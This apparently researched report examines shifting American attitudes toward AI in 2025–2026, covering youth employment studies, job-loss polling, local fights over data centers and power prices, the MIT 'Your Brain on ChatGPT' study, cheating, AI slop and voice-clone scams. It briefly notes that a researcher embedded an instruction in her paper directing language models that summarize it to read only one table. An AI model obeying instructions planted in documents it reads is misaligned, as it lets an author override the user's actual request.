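Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their employment in these jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has fallen by about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. Overhiring does not explain the other 17 points, which came later. The gap also stays much the same when technology companies or computer occupations, where overhiring was most notorious, are excluded.

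Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause of youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that employers have less reason to hire young people when staff work from home, because beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. Many jobs that can be done from home are also among the most exposed to AI. One team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. The Stanford team found that it doesn't, and that young people were also losing ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and have not settled the matter.

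### France and Canada

French data show a pattern similar to the Stanford result. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the French central bank in October 2026, found that since late 2022 companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and argued that jobs that are easier to do remotely are also easier to automate.

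Fewer people were leaving their jobs, though, and French companies that reported using AI heavily had about as many employees as other companies. The French comparison improves on the American exposure ratings because it is based on companies' own reports of AI use. But companies that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, which could hide some job losses.

Canadian data give less support to the AI explanation. Statistics Canada, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

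Young Canadians have had trouble finding work, and by mid-2026 the unemployment rate for 15- to 19-year-olds was above 20%. But the weakness has been concentrated among teenagers, who rarely hold the office jobs that AI threatens most, so something else must be causing much of it. The Bank of Canada has calculated that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI have found it increasingly hard to get hired compared with people in other fields, but its comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

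Most of these studies compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed, so they can miss an effect AI has on both. Axios reported that executives were pausing job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work. If a company froze all its hiring for this reason, AI would have reduced young people's chances of a job there, but comparing the company's more and less exposed jobs would not reveal the effect.

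### More Americans expect fewer jobs

Pessimism about jobs grew much more than general concern about AI. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger rise over a shorter period, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The first five rows below come from Pew's surveys and the last two from Quinnipiac's.

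| Expectation | Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years (2024, 2026) | All adults | 64% | 71% |
| | 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| | 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| | 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| | 65 and over | 58% | 63% |
| Fewer job opportunities (April 2025, March 2026) | All adults | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (April 2025, March 2026) | Employed adults | 21% | 30% |

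Quinnipiac's 14-point rise is far too large to be due to chance. Its first poll came before Amodei's warning and its second after the Amazon layoffs, so either event, or anything in between, could have caused it. YouGov's polls suggest that the warning didn't frighten workers straight away. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry was still low in late June 2025, a month after Amodei's interview, and had risen by the following spring. Either the warning took months to spread or people reacted to something later, such as the layoffs, news of the Stanford study or their own search for work.

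McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern about AI in 2021. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than 70% of Americans said they were worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025). Executives and economists were therefore talking to a public that mostly agreed with them already.

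Young adults changed their minds the most about AI and jobs. In 2024 adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but by 2026 they were just as likely. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born in 1997 or later) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. Young adults also became more worried about AI overall, while older people mostly did not. Fear of job loss fits this pattern better than any other driver discussed so far, because hiring had weakened for the same group whose opinions changed. This does not prove that job fears caused the change, since young adults also differ from older people in other ways, including how much they use AI.

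### Why fear ran ahead of measured losses

In a 2026 poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Yet unemployment among college graduates under 29 has averaged only 3.7% since 2022, compared with 3.1% before the pandemic, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*.

The 27% can be consistent with those figures because many people can know the same person who lost a job. If everyone knows 100 people, and a share *p* of people have lost a job to AI, the chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This reaches 27% when *p* is about 0.3%. Some respondents were probably also wrong about why their friend was laid off, especially if the employer blamed AI.

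In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both views can be reasonable if companies are protecting existing staff and hiring fewer beginners, as the Stanford and French studies suggest. A 45-year-old accountant could then feel safe at work and still worry about a daughter who is studying accounting.

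Other answers suggest that people weren't judging by how exposed their own jobs were to AI. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer opportunities, at 71% and 73%, although language models threaten office work far more than trades such as plumbing. Both groups were probably responding to a general story about AI and jobs, and Amodei's forecast was the best-known version of it.

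The polls also covered expectations about the future, while the studies measured what had already happened. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. But both men could be right, because the five-year period in Amodei's warning doesn't end until May 2030.

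### Does mass unemployment count as a catastrophic risk?

Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would be an ordinary kind of harm on an enormous scale, but it would not involve mass death or loss of human control. Amodei raised a related worry, that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through their economic value. If they lost that value, a small number of very rich people would gain power at everyone else's expense, which is frightening but different from AI taking control.

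Amodei's timetable and the warnings about superintelligence both rest on the expectation that AI will improve very quickly. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 11% in the 43 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would take about 21 years from late 2022 to fall by half. The decline would have to speed up enormously for Amodei's prediction to come true by 2030, and that would probably require AI that can do most of a junior employee's work without supervision. AI able to replace human programmers is also the first milestone in "AI 2027". Accepting Amodei's forecast therefore means accepting much of that scenario's opening, but not its claims about the AI's goals.

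Many people who fear for their jobs have not accepted dramatic predictions about AI's development. Pew's question covers 20 years, and someone can expect AI to shrink the job market over that time while believing it will develop no faster than computers did.

The Yale and Brookings researchers thought their results fitted this slower picture better than the rapid takeoff in "AI 2027". That was a fair reading of the job market in 2025, but employment statistics are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Law firms and hospitals can take years to adopt a tool that an AI company uses on the day it is ready. Only four months after McCrory found no material effect on unemployment, METR estimated that AI had sharply accelerated Anthropic's progress.

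## Local opposition to data centers

Data centers gave people a reason to object to the AI industry even if they never used a chatbot and felt safe in their jobs. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. One built for AI holds thousands of specialized chips for training models or answering users' questions. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the building needs a large cooling system.

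Juriga and Ray (2026), in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*, report that the average data center used 25 megawatts (MW) in 2020, while those opening in 2025 used nearly 80. A 100 MW data center running all month uses 72,000 megawatt-hours. The average American home buys about 0.9 megawatt-hours a month, so one such data center uses as much electricity as about 80,000 homes.

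### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Extra demand makes electricity more expensive because the grid operator has to run costlier power plants. It can also raise the price of keeping plants available. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, where data centers are especially concentrated. PJM holds auctions to pay plant owners for committing to have their plants available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn for the electricity they generate.

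PJM estimates the highest demand it will have to meet, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. Plants in the same area get the same price, set by the most expensive offer PJM needs. A little extra demand can therefore raise the cost of all the capacity customers pay for, including capacity from plants that have been running for decades.

In PJM's July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per MW per day (PJM, *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region*, 2024). Customers began paying the new price in June 2025. In the next auction, in July 2025, the price reached $329.17, the maximum federal regulators allowed (PJM, 2025).

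Take a household that adds 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) to peak demand and whose supplier passes on the full cost. Its yearly payment for capacity would be:

- **Before June 2025:** $28.92 × 0.003 × 365 ≈ $32
- **From June 2025:** $269.92 × 0.003 × 365 ≈ $296
- **From June 2026:** $329.17 × 0.003 × 365 ≈ $360

The first increase adds $22 a month and the second about $5. If the household had been paying $150 a month for electricity, its bill would rise by 15% and then by another 3%. These figures are invented but close to the real ones. *Auction prices spike* (Fazelpoor, 2025) reports that New Jersey residents faced increases of up to 20% in June 2025. PJM expected the second auction to add 1.5–5% to some bills.

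A large data center may also need new substations and transmission lines. Utilities often recover these costs from all their customers over many years, so the other customers keep paying if the data center closes early or never opens. Regulators can prevent much of this cost shifting. *Briefing 11/14/2025* (Data Center Watch, 2025) reports that Kansas requires new users of at least 75 MW to sign long-term contracts, pay for most of the power they reserve even if they don't use it, put up collateral and pay directly for grid upgrades.

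### Are data centers to blame for the increases?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction results without data centers to estimate how much they had added to the cost. It attributed to them $9.3 billion of the 2024 auction's $14.7 billion cost (RTO Insider) and $7.3 billion of the July 2025 auction's $16.1 billion cost (Utility Dive). By the 2024 estimate, data centers accounted for about $16 of the example household's $25 monthly capacity payment in late 2025.

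PJM attributed most of the 2024 jump to power plant retirements. About 6,600 MW of generation had retired or was preparing to, while forecast peak demand had risen by only 3,243 MW, or 2%. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025) explains that PJM had also changed how it calculates what each plant can contribute, which reduced the amount of supply it counted.

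Both accounts can be right. When supply barely covers demand, removing any one of several causes would sharply lower the price. The auction would have cost 63% less without data centers, but it might also have cost far less if the old plants had stayed open. The monitor's figures cover all data centers, including those that stream films and store photographs.

Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.5 billion of the cost in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built (Utility Dive). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, argued that the forecasts were wildly inflated, which would mean households are paying to reserve power for data centers that will never be built. Utilities expected 32,000 MW of new data centers in PJM by 2028. At about $30 billion per 1,000 MW, those would cost nearly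 $1 trillion, far more than companies were spending in the whole country.

Growing demand can also make electricity cheaper. A utility that spends $1 billion a year on its existing grid and sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover that cost. If a data center buys another 2 million without requiring any new equipment, the charge falls to $83. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in October 2025 that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand had grown most since 2019. But the saving depends on spare capacity, and PJM is running out of it. Its July 2026 auction ended 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliability (PJM (2026)).

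Juriga and Ray compared states where data centers of at least 100 MW had opened with states that had none. They found that home electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had been roughly flat since 2022 in both groups, with no sign that households in states with these data centers systematically paid more. This is good evidence against blaming data centers for the whole national rise in bills since 2020. It is weaker evidence about PJM, because states there share the cost of capacity. A family in New Jersey can pay more because of a data center in Virginia, and a comparison between states would not show that. The higher capacity price had also applied for only seven months by the end of 2025.

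The cost of the electricity itself, rather than capacity, was the main reason wholesale power became more expensive in PJM in 2025. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), it rose by 51% per megawatt-hour and accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in PJM's total costs. Data centers contribute to that cost, but so do fuel prices and the weather.

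### Water claims, true and false

Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop, which uses less water but can take more electricity. After Tucson's city council rejected a data center called Project Blue in August 2025, its developer switched to a design that needs far less water. Critics say even efficient systems can strain local water supplies when a campus is large enough, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

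One of the best-known water claims was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The blogger Andy Masley questioned the figure, and Hao acknowledged that it came from a unit error. Google's plan allowed for 169 liters a second, or 14.6 million liters a day, compared with 17.6 million for the district's residents if each uses 200 liters a day.

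The corrected figure is still large for one site in a country with a long drought, and Google later said it would redesign the project to use air cooling. Water use is a serious objection in some places and a minor one in others. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031 because its water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed one there.

### Two rezoning fights

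The Prince William Digital Gateway would have placed up to 37 data centers on about 2,000 acres beside the Manassas National Battlefield in Virginia. Residents objected to the noise, the strain on the grid and the damage to historic land. The county's supervisors approved the rezoning four to three in December 2023, and neighbors and a battlefield preservation group sued. One judge dismissed a lawsuit in October 2024, but another court invalidated the rezoning, and the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in March 2026. The two developers gave up on the project, which the county had spent more than $1.7 million defending.

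In Kansas City, Kansas, a company called Red Wolf wanted to build a $12 billion data center campus on 400 acres near farms and homes. The company didn't say who would use it. The local government backed the rezoning in mid-2025, but neighbors filed protest petitions, so approval required a supermajority. The northern half of the site failed to get one. The southern half went ahead only after eight people withdrew their signatures. Opponents sued, alleging that Red Wolf and its lawyers had helped arrange the withdrawals, and in October a judge let that case continue.

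Many of these disputes involve secrecy. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project late and not be told which company is behind it or how much power it will use. People who might have accepted a data center can reasonably object to this secrecy.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Nearly all national figures on opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch describes itself as a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers. It also sells its reports, and charged $2,500 for the one on spring 2025. Its customers have more reason to pay if opposition looks important, but they also need accurate figures.

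| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | at least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These figures can't be added together because the 2025 total includes the $98 billion from the spring, which leaves about $58 billion for the rest of the year. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives the year's total as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another. Some news reports also made the timing less clear. In January 2026, S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* described the 20 projects from the previous spring as delayed or canceled "in recent months".

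According to Egan (2026), in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, the tracker counted one affected project in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Developers or officials canceled 31 of the 2025 projects and delayed the other 17. More projects were affected in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but their total value was lower.

Two projects make up 60% of the total in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*: the Prince William project, at $24.7 billion, and a project near Phoenix, at $14 billion. Data Center Watch counts the Phoenix project as "blocked" because the developer withdrew its plan in May 2024, but three months later the developer announced a similar project nearby with the local mayor's support.

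Opposition was often only one cause of a delay. According to the $64 billion report, blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since projects also depend on permits, financing and access to power. Industrial Info Resources, a market research company, counted 186 delayed or canceled projects among those due to start construction between 2025 and 2027, and valued them at $97.7 billion. Its list has nearly four times as many projects as Data Center Watch's for 2025, with a much lower average value. The exact sums are not very reliable, but both trackers found many projects in trouble.

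Data center construction kept growing anyway. Spending on it rose by more than 32% in 2025, while construction spending as a whole fell.

### The November 2025 elections

Electricity bills were a major issue in three state elections that November. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to stop data centers from raising everyone else's energy costs. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates. Georgia voters replaced two Republicans with Democrats on the commission that regulates the state's largest power company.

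Data Center Watch reported that opposition to data centers had influenced all three elections. The opposition gave candidates an issue to campaign on, but the results don't show how many votes it changed. Voters in Virginia and New Jersey were also weighing many other issues, and Georgians had been paying for a nuclear plant that went far over budget. In *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Data Center Watch (2026) later found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

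Voters in at least two towns have removed local officials who supported data centers. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member on the ballot who had supported a proposed Amazon data center. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in 2023 for backing a data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later.

### Moratoriums, pledges and lawsuits

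In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums on new data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's because it made no exception for a project that had strong local support. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium when she stopped it from issuing permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. Some counties and towns went further and banned data centers before any developer had applied. Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle.

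In January 2026, Microsoft responded to the opposition by promising to cover its electricity costs, manage its water use and add to local tax revenue. The industry's main lobby group said its members supported paying the full cost of their power. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that paying an electricity bill is different from paying for all the new infrastructure a data center needs. The difference matters most when a planned data center never opens, because the company then has no electricity bill to pay.

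President Trump also said in January that data centers must "pay their own way", and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed with the administration on principles for charging data centers for new power supplies. By September Trump was saying that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Some supporters of data centers claim that Chinese money is behind the opposition, but experts told Rogelberg (2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*) that there was little evidence for this.

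Meanwhile, the conflict has become more bitter. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indiana politician who had supported data centers and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Developers have started fighting local decisions, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. The number of tracked opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, from 396 to 833, but rose only to 843 in the next three. Opposition may be growing more slowly, or the tracker may already have included most of the groups.

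### How much of this is concern about AI?

Opponents of data centers mostly give local reasons. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Egan compares the disputes to those over fracking, wind farms and transmission lines, and thinks they have more to do with protecting a community than with hostility to technology. Someone who objects to the noise of cooling fans would object whether or not the data center was used for AI.

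Polls suggest that by 2026, the wish to keep data centers away from one's own home no longer fully explained the opposition. The $64 billion report cites a survey in which most Americans supported data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026, however, only 21% supported building new data centers in the United States, and 14% supported one in their own community. The two surveys may have asked different questions, but if people objected only to having data centers nearby, the seven-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would probably be larger. Higher bills could explain some of the broader opposition, since they affect people who live far from any data center.

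Dislike of AI probably explains some of the local opposition too. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists AI's threat to jobs alongside power bills, land and water as a reason for opposition. A poll by the research service Heatmap Pro found that AI infrastructure was least popular among Democrats and young people. General concern about AI had also grown most among young adults. But none of these polls measured how many opponents were motivated mainly by AI rather than by bills or noise.

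Catastrophic risk doesn't appear on any of these lists, but some people worried about superintelligence joined the opposition because AI companies can't train larger models without more computing power. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI, and four months later he held his forum on AI's existential threat. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted also targets computing power, though it wouldn't ban data centers.

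A local ban does little to slow AI if the developer builds the same data center in the next county. A national moratorium would do more, but it would leave China free to build. Opponents may also want different things from a settlement. A resident might accept a quiet data center that pays for its own power plant, but someone who fears superintelligence would have no reason to welcome it.

Data centers may have drawn more people's attention to AI than the forecast or the book did, because PJM's capacity prices affect the bills of about one American in five. But the large increase in those bills came in June 2025, near the end of the rise in pessimism that YouGov recorded. Local disputes were already spreading that spring, although each directly involved few people. Higher bills therefore don't explain well why pessimism began to rise, though they better explain why companies and politicians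 later found AI harder to defend.

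## Worries about thinking skills, cheating and fake content

Unlike opposition to data centers, worries about thinking skills, cheating and fake content mostly come from using AI, or from watching children, classmates and strangers online use it. Accounts of 2025 often leave these worries out, though Americans rank them high in surveys. The worries are about everyday harms rather than catastrophic risk. For example, a student can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT, or a grandmother sends money to a scammer who used a cloned voice.

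In June 2025 Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans how the increased use of AI would affect four human abilities:

| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% |

Among adults under 30, 61% expected people to become worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. The survey also asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. One teacher worried that children would never learn to be curious or solve problems for themselves.

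Many people also felt they had little choice about AI. Only 13% thought they had much control over its use in their own lives, and 61% wanted more, up from 55% in 2024. The share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%, nearly matching that increase. Yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Someone can like getting recipes from a chatbot and still resent AI features they didn't ask for.

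### The MIT essay study

The best-known study on the subject that year was *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area to write three essays, each in 20 minutes, on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used Google without AI answers, and 18 used no tools. Later, 18 of the 54 returned to write again on a topic they had already covered. This time, the former ChatGPT users had no tools, and those who had written unaided had ChatGPT.

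All the participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which have electrodes that pick up small voltage changes from brain activity. The researchers used these signals to estimate connectivity, roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another a moment later. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting what they had written minutes earlier. By the third essay, many were mostly copying and pasting.

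People who paste in text are doing a different task from people who compose it, so it would be surprising if their brain activity looked the same. Higher connectivity isn't necessarily better, either. Nataliya Kosmyna, the lead author, said that it can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or a person who is overwhelmed, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

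The fourth session got the most attention because it seemed to show that ChatGPT's effects persist after people stop using it. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the unaided group showed on its third essay, but stronger than that group showed on its first. Lack of practice could explain this, since the former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the study and the unaided group had already written three.

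Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study with this design needs about 159 participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. They also found the EEG statistics hard to assess. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, enough to produce about 50 "significant" results by chance alone. The team corrected for this in some comparisons but didn't clearly explain which ones or how strictly.

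Stanković and colleagues also noticed that the Google group could quote from its essays about as well as the unaided group. If relying on any outside tool weakened memory, the Google group should have done worse. The result fits the narrower conclusion that people remember little of a text they didn't write.

### How the study became "ChatGPT makes you dumber"

The study appeared online on 10 June 2025, before peer review. A week later, Time published Chow (2025), *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*. Headlines soon said that ChatGPT was making people dumber, according to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "harm". They complained that many people had used chatbots to summarize the paper. Kosmyna had expected this and put an instruction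 in the text telling language models to read only one table.

The researchers bear some responsibility for the headlines. In their abstract, they warn of "a likely decrease in learning skills", which they didn't measure. Kosmyna told Chow that she had released the paper early because she feared some policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten". She also said that developing brains were at the highest risk, but the study included no children.

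### Cheating in colleges

Coverage of cheating had taken off a month earlier, when New York Magazine published James Walsh's article "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College". Deseret News (2025) credited it with starting a nationwide conversation. In an extract published by Longreads (2025), a student said she saw "beauty in trying to plan your essay" but would still rather get good grades. By September, teachers were telling the Associated Press that take-home essays and tests were becoming obsolete (Gecker, 2025). In May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to supervise all in-person exams, ending a 133-year-old honor code (Fortune, 2026).

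The claim that "everyone" uses AI to cheat appears to be an exaggeration. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys designed to make it easier for students to admit cheating, in which 20–34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. The surveys don't show how often they did so. Among high school students, surveys found little or no change in self-reported cheating after ChatGPT came out, but students may not admit to cheating or may disagree about what counts as cheating.

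A newsletter from OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject, described students at California Polytechnic State University who mostly considered their own use of ChatGPT responsible but trusted other students' use less. They may have been too suspicious of their classmates or too lenient about their own use. Either way, honest students who believe that everyone else is cheating have a reason to cheat too.

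### Stronger evidence since 2025

Larger studies have since provided better evidence for the worry about skills, at least for people who let AI do the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and another solved them without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

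That gap was partly an artifact. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants were less likely to be excluded if they had an assistant. A second experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had an assistant. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant.

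Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary schoolwork, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but ALEKS's graph problems require them to read a plot and move parts of it around, which is much harder to hand over. The researchers therefore compared the time students spent on each type. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters that compounds to

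1 − 0.972¹¹ ≈ 27%

The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. If they had become faster at word problems, they would have sped up on the supervised tests too.

Students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, a fall of that size would bring them down to about 53%. The estimate uses only 6,698 answers, and the plausible range is a fall of 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. The records don't show who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason students would do worse on word problems when supervised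 and much better when unsupervised.

How people use AI seems to matter more for learning than whether they use it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with about 1,000 high school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%, and a version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided most of the loss. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants.

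In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Few of the studies took place in American schools, and none could show effects over years. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the public's main fear, which is a lasting decline in people's ability to think.

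### Sora, slop and cloned voices

Fake content became much easier to make in autumn 2025. On 30 September OpenAI launched Sora, an app built on its new video model, Sora 2. Users typed a description and got a short, realistic video with sound, which others could watch in an endless feed like TikTok's. They could also record their face and voice and let friends put them into videos. The app was available only by invitation, in the United States and Canada, but had a million downloads in less than five days.

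OpenAI put a moving watermark on Sora videos, and tools for removing it appeared within days. In October the company blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. Meta had launched its own feed of AI videos, Vibes, a few days before Sora.

Critics called much of this material "slop", meaning low-quality content that people use AI to produce in bulk. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year. Publishing thousands of videos that hardly anyone likes can be profitable if each one costs very little to make. If a platform pays $1 per thousand views, a video that cost $500 to film needs 500,000 views to break even, while one that cost ten cents to generate needs 100.

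Criminals use AI to impersonate people and steal money. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, such as a clip on social media, and a caller can then pose as a grandchild who needs bail money. In May 2025 the FBI warned of AI voice messages imitating senior US officials. Two months later, it emerged that an impostor using an AI version of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice had contacted three foreign ministers. Scammers also use faked pictures of celebrities to advertise bogus investments. One man told Pew that AI "can very easily be used to fake people's likeness and voice".

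In Pew's June survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell, and only 12% were extremely or very confident. This doubt does damage even when nothing is faked, because a politician filmed doing something wrong can claim that the video is AI-generated.

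People could ask a chatbot whether content is fake, but doing so may weaken their own ability to tell. Mansoor describes a four-week MIT study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. AI assistants helped people spot fakes, but those who relied on them too much became worse at it.

### Why the timing is hard to trace

These worries can spread through personal experience, without a lawsuit, a bestseller or a campaign. A student may notice that starting an essay alone has become difficult, or a parent may get a strange phone call. In a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025, 53% of Americans said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). If a few more people have such experiences each week, worry will grow gradually, with no sudden jump to link to an event.

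The best-known events of the year mostly came too late to explain the survey results. Pew finished interviewing two days before Time covered the MIT study. In early September, weeks before Sora came out, 86% of Americans were already at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, according to Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026). That phrase also covers a chatbot's unintentional errors. The Wisconsin survey began a week after Sora's launch, and 64% agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. There is no comparable figure from September, so it is unclear how much Sora contributed to that result.

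Pew has published no earlier figures for its questions about creativity and relationships, so they can't show whether opinion changed after Walsh's article on cheating came out. The question about control does have earlier figures, and its six-point rise is too large to be due to chance. That rise happened between the 2024 survey and June 2025, a period that includes the rise in pessimism YouGov recorded. Growing everyday contact with AI could have contributed to both.

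How often people interact with AI can't alone explain why young adults changed their minds the most. In Pew's survey, 37% of people aged 30 to 49 said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 33% of adults under 30, yet overall concern rose far less in the older group between 2024 and 2026. This may be because a 40-year-old who has ChatGPT write a report already knows how to write one, while many people under 30 are still learning.

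## The fight over blocking state AI laws

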